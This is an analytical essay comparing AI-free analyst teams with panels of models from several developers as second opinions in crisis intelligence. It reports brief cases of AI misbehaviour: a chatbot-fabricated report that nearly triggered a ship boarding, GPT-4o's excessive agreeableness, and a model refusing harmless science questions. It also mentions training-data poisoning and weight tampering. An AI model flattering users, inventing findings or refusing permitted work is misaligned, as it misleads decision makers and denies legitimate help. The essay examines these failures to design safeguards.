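# Human-only analysis or several AI models: two ways to get an independent check in a crisis

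## Why crisis analysis needs a second opinion, and what makes one independent

Crisis analysis means telling a government's leaders, within hours or days, what a foreign state is doing and what it will probably do next. Intelligence agencies and defence ministries do most of this work, and they have long asked people outside the first team for a second assessment, to catch mistakes before leaders act on them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, now contribute to the first assessment, which raises the question of whether the second should come from analysts who don't use AI or from other developers' models. No published trial compares the two arrangements in a real crisis. The evidence comes from forecasting, medical diagnosis, model benchmarks, wargames and the history of intelligence, and some of it is more relevant than the rest.

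In a hypothetical crisis, a country's neighbour moves forty thousand troops to the shared border and announces an exercise. Satellite images show fuel trucks and a field hospital, but in an intercepted message a staff officer books trains to take the units home next week. The leaders have two days to judge whether the neighbour is training or preparing to attack. Mobilising against an exercise could frighten the neighbour into war, but waiting would use up the only time they have to prepare for a real attack. Their main team, working with a language model, reports that an exercise is more likely, and the leaders want a check on that conclusion.

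They could set up a human-only channel. A *channel* is a person, team or model that produces its own assessment of a question before seeing anyone else's. It is *human-only* when its analysts use no language model at any stage of their work. For example, six analysts would work from the raw file, which contains the images, the intercept in its original language and the record of the neighbour's past exercises. They would translate the intercept and edit their prose without a chatbot.

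Or they could run a *multi-model panel*, in which staff give the same file to several models from different *families*. A family is the group of models that one developer builds from a common base. Each model returns a probability of attack, with reasons, and none receives another's answer. The process takes minutes.

A *hybrid* uses at least one human-only channel and at least one model channel. Here the six analysts and two of the models work in parallel, and an official opens all the answers at the same time.

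The two arrangements clearly differ in speed and cost. It is harder to tell which is more likely to notice if the main team has misread the situation at the border.

### How language models enter the analysis

The shift to using AI models in intelligence analysis is recent. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, drew on workshops in Washington and Canberra. It listed the stages of an analyst's work that models could already speed up: finding new data, conceiving a report, applying tradecraft (the profession's rules for weighing evidence) and checking classification. It also found that managers in both countries were banning such tools or limiting them to narrow jobs like summarising documents.

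Much of that caution has gone. By June 2026, some 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using the department's GenAI.mil platform (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Few of them write crisis assessments, but the intelligence agencies are also adopting AI. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the American intelligence community could become obsolete if it does not change.

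In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report produced with AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells it in detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked harder at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and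 called off the operation (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One case can't show how often such errors happen, but it does show how one can spread. The formatting step may have done as much harm as the misidentification, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a document that commanders habitually trust. To be useful, a second team would have had to go back to the manifest, because starting from the finished report would have meant starting from the false cargo, even if nobody on the team had ever used a chatbot.

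In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) argue that AI could either reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group under pressure to settle on one view and stop testing it. At the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, they took a group of technology and regional experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. An AI assistant could challenge leaders' assumptions, argue against the plan they prefer and suggest more options. That would also weaken anchoring, the habit of fixating on whichever option came first. But a group that trusts the system too much may converge on the system's view. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and an analyst who would happily contradict a colleague might hesitate to contradict the AI.

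The experts in the workshop did not defer to the imaginary assistant they were offered. They wanted to know how it reached its recommendations and to weigh these against the views of the human experts in the room, which took time. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds a system may gain influence through it, since a defence ministry's model might recommend different actions from another agency's. If one ministry buys and configures every model on a panel, it could bring that problem into all of them.

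A workshop with an imaginary assistant produces arguments but no measurements, so we cannot use it to determine which effect is stronger. Still, the groupthink half of the argument depends on people seeing the model's answer before they commit to their own, which the definition of a channel rules out. Six analysts who must write down a probability before seeing the model's cannot be influenced by it, but they can still make the same mistake on their own.

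### Four differences that are easy to confuse

People call two assessments "independent" on the strength of quite different observations.

*Different wording* is the weakest of these. Two memos on the border may share no sentence, yet both take the message about the trains at face value. Language models easily produce this kind of variety, since one model asked twice will write two differently worded memos. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from several models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* and found that many of the probabilities were highly correlated, though they note that the written reasoning behind them may differ.

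*Different conclusions* are more useful during a crisis. If one channel expects an attack and another an exercise, at least one of them is wrong, and leaders know what to investigate. But a single disagreement is weak evidence that two channels are independent, and agreement is weak evidence that they aren't, because competent channels responding to the same facts should agree most of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, show this with a jury. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, guilt is more likely, and so it is more likely that a second competent juror thinks so too. Their opinions correlate even though neither has influenced the other, and there is no reason to want to remove that correlation. A sensible test of independence therefore holds the truth fixed. It looks only at cases in which the neighbour really was preparing to attack,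 and checks whether one channel was more likely to miss the preparations when the other did.

That test checks whether two channels make different errors. *Error correlation* measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Estimating it requires many questions with known answers. Nobody can estimate it from a single crisis that is still under way, and governments have few past crises to study, which is why much of the evidence comes from other fields.

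*Different exposure to attack* concerns *compromise*, which is deliberate interference by an adversary that changes what a channel concludes. Two channels may have made unrelated errors for years and still take their reports from the same database, so an intruder who alters it affects the conclusions of both. Conversely, two teams from the same staff college may share blind spots but work in separate buildings from separate sources, so an adversary would have to reach each of them. A record of past errors gives little warning of compromise, because an adversary chooses when to interfere and has good reason to wait for a crisis.

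### Common causes and shared bias

Putting channels in separate rooms stops them from influencing one another, but their errors may still be related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it "a tempting mistake" to conclude that separation makes errors unrelated. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same heat and noise. In crisis assessments, a *common cause* is a single fault, source or attack that affects several channels at once.

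Suppose the message about the trains is a plant. The neighbour is going to attack, knows that someone is listening, and has a staff officer book trains that will never run. The main team, the six analysts and all the models receive the message and lean toward "exercise", and their agreement looks like confirmation. The false report on the Chinese ship was a similar common cause, although nobody planted it.

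In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why several opinions can be better than one. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When three independent channels are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such channels, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

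Now suppose the channels all rely on the same intercepted message. In this invented example, each channel is right 80% of the time when the message is genuine and 30% of the time when it is a plant.

| | One channel | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message genuine | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Message planted | 30% | 22% | 10% |

Adding channels helps in ordinary cases but makes things worse under deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. If we hold constant everything the voters have in common, their remaining errors may well be independent. But what they have in common will sometimes include misleading evidence, and then they are more likely to be wrong than right. Having more people or models judge the same intercept cannot fix this. A channel that works without the intercept might, and so might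 one assigned to investigate how the listeners obtained it.

*Shared bias* is an error in one direction that all channels make, and averaging cannot remove it. Unlike a planted message, which distorts the analysis of one crisis, a shared bias affects the analysis of every crisis. For example, all the channels might underrate the chance that a state will start a war that looks ruinous for it, because most states in the historical record decided against one. If each channel puts the chance of attack twenty points too low, the average will be twenty points too low whether there are three channels or three hundred. Nothing inside the panel reveals the bias, because the channels can show a healthy amount of disagreement while their estimates still center on the wrong number.

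### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a way of expressing how much correlation costs. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A short formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives that smaller number, the *effective number of votes*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models. For *n* channels whose errors correlate at *r* on average:

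effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each channel's errors have variance *v* and every pair of channels correlates at *r*, the average of *n* channels has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The average of *m* fully independent channels has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

For the three models on the border panel it gives the following.

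| Error correlation *r* | Effective votes from three channels | Ceiling, however many channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none |
| 0.39 | about 1.7 | about 2.6 |
| 0.77 | about 1.2 | about 1.3 |

The two positive values are measured averages. Kohli found an average of 0.39 among nine models labelling pairs of sentences, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three models on forecasting questions. Neither task is crisis analysis. At 0.77, leaders who treat three agreeing models as three independent opinions have the equivalent of only a little more than one.

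The ceiling in the last column is 1 / r. As the panel grows, the (n − 1) × r in the denominator grows with it, so after a handful of members each new one adds almost nothing. A ministry with a correlated panel gains more from adding one channel whose errors are less like the others' than from adding five more of the same kind.

The formula treats every pair of channels as about equally correlated. Kohli compared it with a method that drops this assumption and got almost the same answer for the nine models. A hybrid needs more care, because two models may resemble each other far more than either resembles a team of analysts, and a single average *r* would then hide the difference the hybrid was meant to exploit.

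A more serious limitation is that correlation measures how errors vary together around each channel's own average, so it misses errors that are always there. Suppose the three channels estimate every evening how many troops are at the border, and each estimate is on average twenty thousand too low, with scatter that is unrelated from one channel to the next. Then *r* is 0 and the formula gives three full votes, but the average of the three estimates is still twenty thousand too low. When researchers score answers only as right or wrong, correlation does partly reveal a shared lean toward one answer, because the channels fail together on questions where the other answer is correct.

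### Why spread alone is not worth having

A second piece of arithmetic joins independence to accuracy. It applies when channels give probabilities and an official averages them. Score each forecast by its squared error: the distance between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not, multiplied by itself. Lower is better. Then, as Aitchison and colleagues set out, crediting Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby's work of 1994:

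panel's squared error = members' average squared error − members' spread

Spread is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from the panel's average. The relation is exact and requires no assumptions, including independence.

Suppose the three channels put the chance of attack at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the attack comes. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137. The panel's forecast is the mean, 0.7, and the members lie 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 away from it. The average of those squared distances is the spread, 0.047. Subtracting the spread from 0.137 gives the panel's squared error, 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between its forecast and the outcome.

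So a panel that averages its members' forecasts never does worse than its average member, and the more its members disagree, the bigger the gap. That is the mathematical case for wanting different opinions, but it doesn't guarantee that adding a dissenter will improve the forecast. The panel's error of 0.09 is smaller than its members' average error but larger than the errors of two of the three members. The channel at 0.4 supplied most of the spread, and without it the forecast would have been 0.85 and the error only about 0.02. Had the troops gone home instead, the same channel would have been the most valuable member, because it pulled the panel from 0.85 down to 0.7. The spread is 0.047 in both cases, since it measures only how far apart the channels are and can't show which of them is right.

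Random noise also produces spread, but it can make the panel less accurate. Suppose all three channels forecast a 0.8 probability of an attack, and the attack comes. The panel's error is 0.04 and its spread is zero. Now suppose an official tries to add diversity by having each channel toss a coin and add or subtract 0.2, so that every forecast becomes either 1.0 or 0.6. On average, these independent tosses raise the spread from zero to 0.027, but they also double the members' average error to 0.08 and raise the panel's error from 0.04 to 0.053.

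The same problem arises when machine-learning researchers combine models into ensembles. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that it is generally difficult to maximise the spread among members without disturbing their bias. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) expresses an ensemble's expected error as the noise in the outcomes plus the members' average bias and average variance, minus their diversity. If every channel underrates the neighbour's willingness to fight, the mistake raises the average bias without adding any diversity to offset it. A channel that guesses at random adds diversity, but also more than enough variance to cancel it. The second opinion worth seeking comes from a channel that knows something about the neighbour and whose errors have different causes from those of the other channels.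 How much accuracy the leaders should give up to get one depends on how similar their existing channels are.

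## The case for analysts who work without AI

The most direct way to get a channel whose errors have different causes from a model's is to staff it with people and keep the models out. The case for doing this starts with how those people differ from the models. It also requires that they judge well and that somebody act on what they say, and the history of human second opinions is discouraging on both counts.

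### What the analysts don't share with the models

A model depends on its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), on software that its developer keeps updating, and on a *host*, the company or agency whose servers run it. A fault in any of these can bias every answer the model gives. If an update makes the main team's model give too much weight to intercepted messages, the six analysts on the border crisis won't share the fault, because they don't use the model. This part of the case holds however capable models become, but it is limited because the analysts can read the same planted message as everyone else.

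Analysts have to be separated from AI before they begin their analysis. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, argues that models now affect how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, well before anyone reaches a conclusion. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano similarly write that early military systems for handling surveillance material have narrowed the choices people see before any human review begins. Neither work measures the effect. But if it is real, an analyst who checks a model's three explanations for the fuel trucks could reject all three and never think of a fourth, so their check would not count as human-only analysis.

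The six may also know things that no model learned in training. One might have spent three years as an attaché in the neighbour's capital and know which generals like to bluff. Access to secrets gives them no lasting advantage, because governments can feed classified files to a model. The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident was already combining classified signals intelligence with open sources. Experience that nobody wrote down is a stronger argument for using them, but only measurement can show whether it makes their errors differ from those of models.

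An adversary who plants documents in a model's training data or tampers with its weights gains nothing against analysts who never use the model, and would have to deceive, bribe or recruit them instead. That may be no harder. But unless one planted source reaches both the analysts and the model, getting them to agree on a falsehood takes two operations, and the discovery of either could expose the other.

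The analysts can also carry on if every model becomes unavailable. A developer might suspend access, a government might order models offline after a security scare, or an attack might cut the link to the data centre. Buying from several developers protects against one of them suspending access, but does little if the link is cut. Six people with a printed file can still give an answer if they are used to working that way.

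### Who has argued for it

A brief search of military, intelligence and nuclear-command writing found nobody who argues for exactly this arrangement, so the case has to be assembled from related arguments.

Pfaff comes closest to making this case, worrying that AI pulls analysts toward the most common interpretation, sounds more authoritative than it should, and deprives junior staff of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn to think. Yet Pfaff proposes using several models and human judgment together, with a record of what the AI contributed and which prompts produced it. Pfaff also holds that AI cannot think. The case for a human-only channel doesn't need that claim and is stronger without it, because even a brilliant model would depend on a host that can fail.

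Annett and Giordano want to integrate people and machines more tightly, with compulsory human checkpoints, and explicitly reject separate roles for the two. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) calls for trained red teams, groups whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions, in US Army units down to the battalion, but does not argue for banning AI from their work. Oren points out that the Army stopped funding its red-team school in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million elsewhere. A September 2024 query of the Army's records found only 235 red-team positions across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve.

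Pfaff diagnoses the problem, and Oren addresses staffing. The idea of isolating one team from another comes from older experiments in competing analysis, which did not involve AI.

### How the channel would run

For the border crisis, the six might be two military analysts, a linguist, the former attaché, a specialist in the neighbour's politics and someone from outside the region who will ask obvious questions. An official other than the main team's chief should appoint them and look for people who disagreed about the neighbour before the crisis.

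The analysts would give up chatbots, machine translation, automatic summaries, writing assistants and any search tool that uses a language model to rank or answer. Dictionaries, spreadsheets, maps and plain keyword search are harmless. The definition also permits software that counts vehicles in satellite images, since it need not involve a language model. But a miscount would mislead both teams, so the analysts should count the vehicles themselves.

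Each analyst first writes down, alone, a probability of attack, the main reasons for it and the evidence that would change it. The six then talk and agree on a team probability, with the individual ones attached. An official who belongs to neither team stamps the time on the document and locks it away until the main team has finished. The analysts can revise their view after reading the main team's assessment, but the official keeps the original because that is the version to score once the outcome is known.

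The leaders who must decide whether to mobilise then read the assessment itself rather than a summary by the main team's chief. If they act against it, somebody records why.

### Team B, 1976

The best-known attempt at something similar began in 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the White House, asked for a "competitive analysis". The board thought that the official National Intelligence Estimates were underrating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

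According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board then commissioned three outside groups, collectively "Team B", to examine the data that the government's own analysts, "Team A", were using. Two groups studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives. The two teams had only occasional contact while drafting, then confronted each other formally three times. They were nearly channels in the sense used here, though Team B knew the earlier estimates and existed because its sponsors disliked them.

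Pavel Podvig recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that Team B's report emphasized the view that Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability, meaning the power to destroy American nuclear forces before they could be used. Team B also described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and forecast a military build-up to match.

Most of this was wrong. Podvig judges that even a theoretical ability to strike American missiles would probably have brought Moscow no real political gain. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, reviewed the declassified records and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved mistaken. Soviet leaders appear to have been frightened. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe a 1972 exercise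 at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of their industrial capacity. A 1995 study they published, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. The study criticized US analysis in general, so Team B seems to have gone further in a direction in which the official view was already wrong.

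The Senate committee examined why the exercise disappointed, without ruling on who was right about the Soviet Union. The two technical groups had a real exchange with their counterparts and made useful criticisms. The group on objectives also made some useful technical criticisms, but it had little exchange with its counterparts on the broader issues. Its members came from one end of the range of opinion, so the outcome was "predetermined". The group spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and the Director of Central Intelligence had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement, called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

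Team B widened the range of judgments, but anyone who knew its members could have guessed the objectives group's answer before the group opened the files, so readers could learn little about the evidence from its disagreement. A human-only channel could fail in the same way if the minister who wants a mobilisation also picks the six analysts. The committee's remedy was to keep commissioning outside critiques, but from groups with a broader range of views and under closer supervision.

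### Israel's devil's advocates, 1973 to 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence service had judged war unlikely. American analysts made the same mistake. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, reproduces some of what they wrote that week. In one report, the CIA relayed a Syrian officer's assurance that troops were massing near Israel out of fear of an Israeli attack. On 4 October, analysts concluded in a joint assessment that major hostilities remained unlikely. On the day of the attack, the CIA wrote in its daily bulletin that "a military adventure now would be suicidal" for Syria's normally cautious president.

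These analysts had seen the tanks, but they went wrong by assuming that a state would not start a war it looked likely to lose. A second team that shared this assumption would have confirmed their answer. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, did not share it. According to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, he gave the government a correct warning, which it did not heed.

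Israel's official inquiry blamed the dominance of military intelligence (Aman) over the national assessment, and called for more than one centre of analysis. The government let most of the inquiry's recommendations lapse, but the army had its regional commands produce competing analyses, other agencies set up analytic departments, and Aman created a devil's-advocate unit.

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the unit's staff as experienced officers known for unconventional thinking and respected by other analysts. They wrote papers against the assessments of Aman's regular departments, and also explored sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision makers. Separately, any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo criticising the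 conclusions of their own department, though few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have absorbed their views. He ran Aman's research division until 2006, so his account of its open culture deserves some caution.

On paper the unit satisfied most of the rules above, and in September 2023 it seems to have been right. By then most of Israel's leadership believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet and feared retaliation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the unit's head challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October. He sent notes to decision makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and argued the point again the next day before the head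 of military intelligence. He argued on strategic grounds that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority threatened its position. The account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. It gives no count of earlier warnings that proved wrong, so it is hard to know how much weight these four deserved at the time.

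Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a sergeant in signals intelligence who also warned senior officers that Hamas had practised its attack plan and had the forces to carry it out. "It sounds imaginary to me," a lieutenant colonel replied. Young women who watched the border from observation posts reported preparations too, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later: Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recounts that one of them was threatened with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". Hanauer and Connell blame the failure mainly on leaders who would not listen to their own analysts, within a military hierarchy that gave junior people, especially women, little credit.

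Adding a second agency did not help much either. In 1973 Aman alone assessed Egypt and Syria, but in 2023 it shared responsibility for Gaza with the domestic security service, Shin Bet, which also missed the signs. Roll notes that the mistaken view of Hamas was not confined to one agency and came to a considerable extent from the political leadership. Jones and Geist Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, likewise find that the agencies deferred to assumptions set in the Prime Minister's Office. Two agencies that take their assumptions from the same office share a source of error, even if their analysts never meet.

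Israel has since decided to strengthen the unit by raising its head's rank to brigadier general and extending its authority across all of Aman, All Israel News reports, citing Army Radio. The higher rank may make the next warning harder to dismiss. Aman is also making all its staff study Arabic and Islamic culture, including technical staff whose jobs never required either, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* (2026) reports the more radical change that the army will base its readiness on what enemies can do, regardless of what analysts think those enemies intend. This protects Israel if every channel is wrong at once, but it is expensive because it requires keeping far more troops on alert.

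### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This judgement helped justify the invasion of March 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Several agencies had endorsed the estimate, which made it look like several opinions. But much of the case on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories and later admitted that he had made the story up. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts knew him mainly through its reports. If the errors of six agencies on the biological question had a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, the formula for effective votes would count the six as 1.2 independent votes.

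The dissent that did appear came from people who had other knowledge to draw on. Most agencies thought a shipment of aluminium tubes bound for Iraq was meant for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme at all. They were right, but although their objections appeared in the estimate, its main conclusion did not change.

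A rule against chatbots would not have prevented these failures. Analysts failed together because they trusted one defector, assumed that an enemy would share their view of which wars were foolish, or worked for leaders who had already settled the question. Besides working without AI, the six analysts therefore need at least some sources that the main team lacks, and an instruction to ask what the main team is taking for granted. Famous failures are a skewed sample, though, because there is usually no inquiry when a second opinion persuades a government not to make a mistake.

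### Assigned and sincere dissent

A government could instead order someone to argue the other side. American intelligence agencies considered this after 1973. As Marchio recounts, Colby wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and in 1974 his staff interviewed senior managers about how to build one. Most were against it. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts toward extreme positions because everyone, including the advocate, knows it is role-play. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. A few would allow it where a mistake would be very serious, as it would be in a crisis. The staff also noticed that the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect, and the effort produced no formal mechanism.

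These opinions came from people whose work the advocate would have criticised, but experiments give them some support. In a study published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that a person who sincerely held a minority view prompted more and better ideas from a group than one who had been told to argue it. The groups were solving problems in a laboratory, which is very different from estimating an enemy's intentions.

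A simpler reason to prefer sincere disagreement is that it is better evidence that the main team is wrong. Suppose the main team is wrong in 20% of crises. A devil's advocate objects every time, so an objection leaves that chance at 20%, whatever the merit of the arguments. Suppose a channel that says what it believes disagrees with the main team in 60% of the cases where the main team is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. When this channel disagrees, the chance that the main team is wrong rises to 60%. The head of the Israeli unit apparently believed what he was saying in September 2023, but his job was to object, and his readers may have discounted his views for that reason. The six analysts should therefore have no duty to disagree. They are instructed to say how likely an attack is, and in most crises they will probably agree with the main team.

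### Two objections

AI may still influence analysts who don't use it, because someone may have used a model to translate an intercept, choose which of ten thousand images to pass on, or write a foreign news story in the file. Excluding AI completely is unrealistic, but the analysts can work from originals where they exist, label every item that a model helped produce or select, and draw a random sample of the material that the software discarded. If their conclusion depends on a labelled item, they can tell leaders that their second opinion is not fully independent on that point.

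The analysts may also be slow, or out of practice on the day the models fail. Oren concedes that red teaming can lengthen planning, and six people cannot read as much in an hour as a model can. The remedy for slowness is to give them one question, with a deadline, about a country they already follow. Pfaff fears that analysts who lean on AI will lose their skills, so the worry about practice is a stronger objection to having no human-only team than to having one. But the team could not exist only for emergencies. To stay in practice, the six would have to produce assessments every month, most of them about exercises that turn out to be only exercises.

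## The case for models from several developers

A panel of models needs no monthly practice to stay ready. Staff can run it again whenever a new satellite image arrives.

Staff can also rerun the panel with part of the evidence missing. Suppose an official doubts the message about the trains. The six analysts have read it, and telling them to disregard it may not undo its influence. A model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless staff switch on a memory feature, so they can delete the message and ask again. If the panel's probability of attack rises from 25% to 70%, the leaders' reassurance depended on one intercept. The rerun can't show whether the message is a plant, but the leaders now know what to investigate first. Staff can do the same for every item in the file.

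### Testing the panel before a crisis

A ministry can find out how well a panel forecasts before relying on it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used records from ForecastBench, a project that collects forecasting questions and scores models once the outcomes are known. The records cover 8,556 questions, divided into 22,162 yes-or-no parts, and forecasts from 313 combinations of model, prompt and available information. The six analysts, at one assessment a month, would need more than nine years to answer the 113 questions that Aitchison and colleagues used in a single study.

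With thousands of scored answers, staff can directly measure how correlated the models' errors are. If two candidate models are near-duplicates, the ministry can replace one before the crisis. The six analysts' record would be too short to measure the correlation between their errors.

Past questions are a fair test only if the model's training data doesn't contain the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended, but on only 44% of those settled afterwards. The combined forecast of five small models had 36% more error than that of ten commercial models on the full set of questions, but only 9% more on questions settled after every model's training data ended. So a ministry can't test its panel on the October 1973 war, because the models have all trained on histories of it. It has to use recent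 events, and few of those are crises.

The measurements also go out of date, so staff have to repeat the tests whenever a developer replaces a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the leading model changes every month and maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Faults that belong to one developer

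Some faults come from a single company's decisions. In spring 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company attributed this to changes in training, including rewarding answers that users had rated highly. If an analyst had told the model that the main team expected an exercise, it might have repeated that view as a finding. That summer xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions, as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf recounts in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

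Rival developers are unlikely to make the same change to their models in the same week. Suppose two models put the chance of attack at 0.6 and 0.65, and a third, which has a new fault, puts it at 0.1. A ministry that had bought only the faulty model would tell its leaders the chance was 0.1. The average of the three estimates is 0.45, and their median, the middle value, is 0.6.

Developers also set different rules about what their models will discuss, so if one model refuses questions about a possible chemical attack, another may answer them. James Marks, a retired general who once commanded the US Army's intelligence centre, cites reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and chemistry when it came out (Marks 2026, *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*).

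### "Ensemble governance" and the second supplier

In *AI in Government* (2025), a writer who signs as prue proposed something close to a multi-model panel, called "ensemble governance". Governments would base critical analyses on several different models and compare the outputs, so that errors peculiar to one model would stand out. A human would stay accountable for the decision. Small specialised models, which may be easier to audit, would be used alongside the large general ones. The rules would be strictest where mistakes do the most harm, as in national security and the courts.

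The essay includes a scenario much like the border crisis. Several governments use models with similar designs, tuned on the same diplomatic texts, and all the models mistake minor drills for preparations for war. Officials are used to trusting the models, so they escalate. The author admits that the scenario is "somewhat absurd", but it shows that ensemble governance works only if the models really differ.

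Marks argues more narrowly that the armed forces should buy AI from several companies, since no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network. Marks would include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't alter or withdraw a downloaded copy, so a ministry's test results for the model would stay valid.

Both writers favour policies that would direct public money to particular kinds of company. The ensemble-governance essay urges governments to buy in ways that help AI startups, and it doesn't list an employer for its author. Marks is head of geopolitical strategy at Academy Securities, an investment bank, and founded an advisory firm, according to Informa Connect's profile *James "Spider" Marks*. *Fortune*, which published his article, mentions neither role. Neither role proves that he has a stake in an AI supplier.

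As a precedent, prue points to American chip purchases from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the defence department required that at least two plants be able to make each critical component. This supports buying from several developers to keep answers available if one supplier fails, but it doesn't show that the answers would be independent. The second plant's chips had to behave exactly like the first's, whereas a second opinion is useless if it comes from a model that behaves exactly like the first. Somebody still has to check whether the models' answers are independent.

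Engelland argues in *Why consensus is not verification* that AI advisers should preserve their disagreements, since agreement among models often reflects shared blind spots. Engelland works for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants. Following Engelland's advice on the border panel would mean showing the leaders all three probabilities and the reasons for each, along with any average.

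### What the Pentagon has bought

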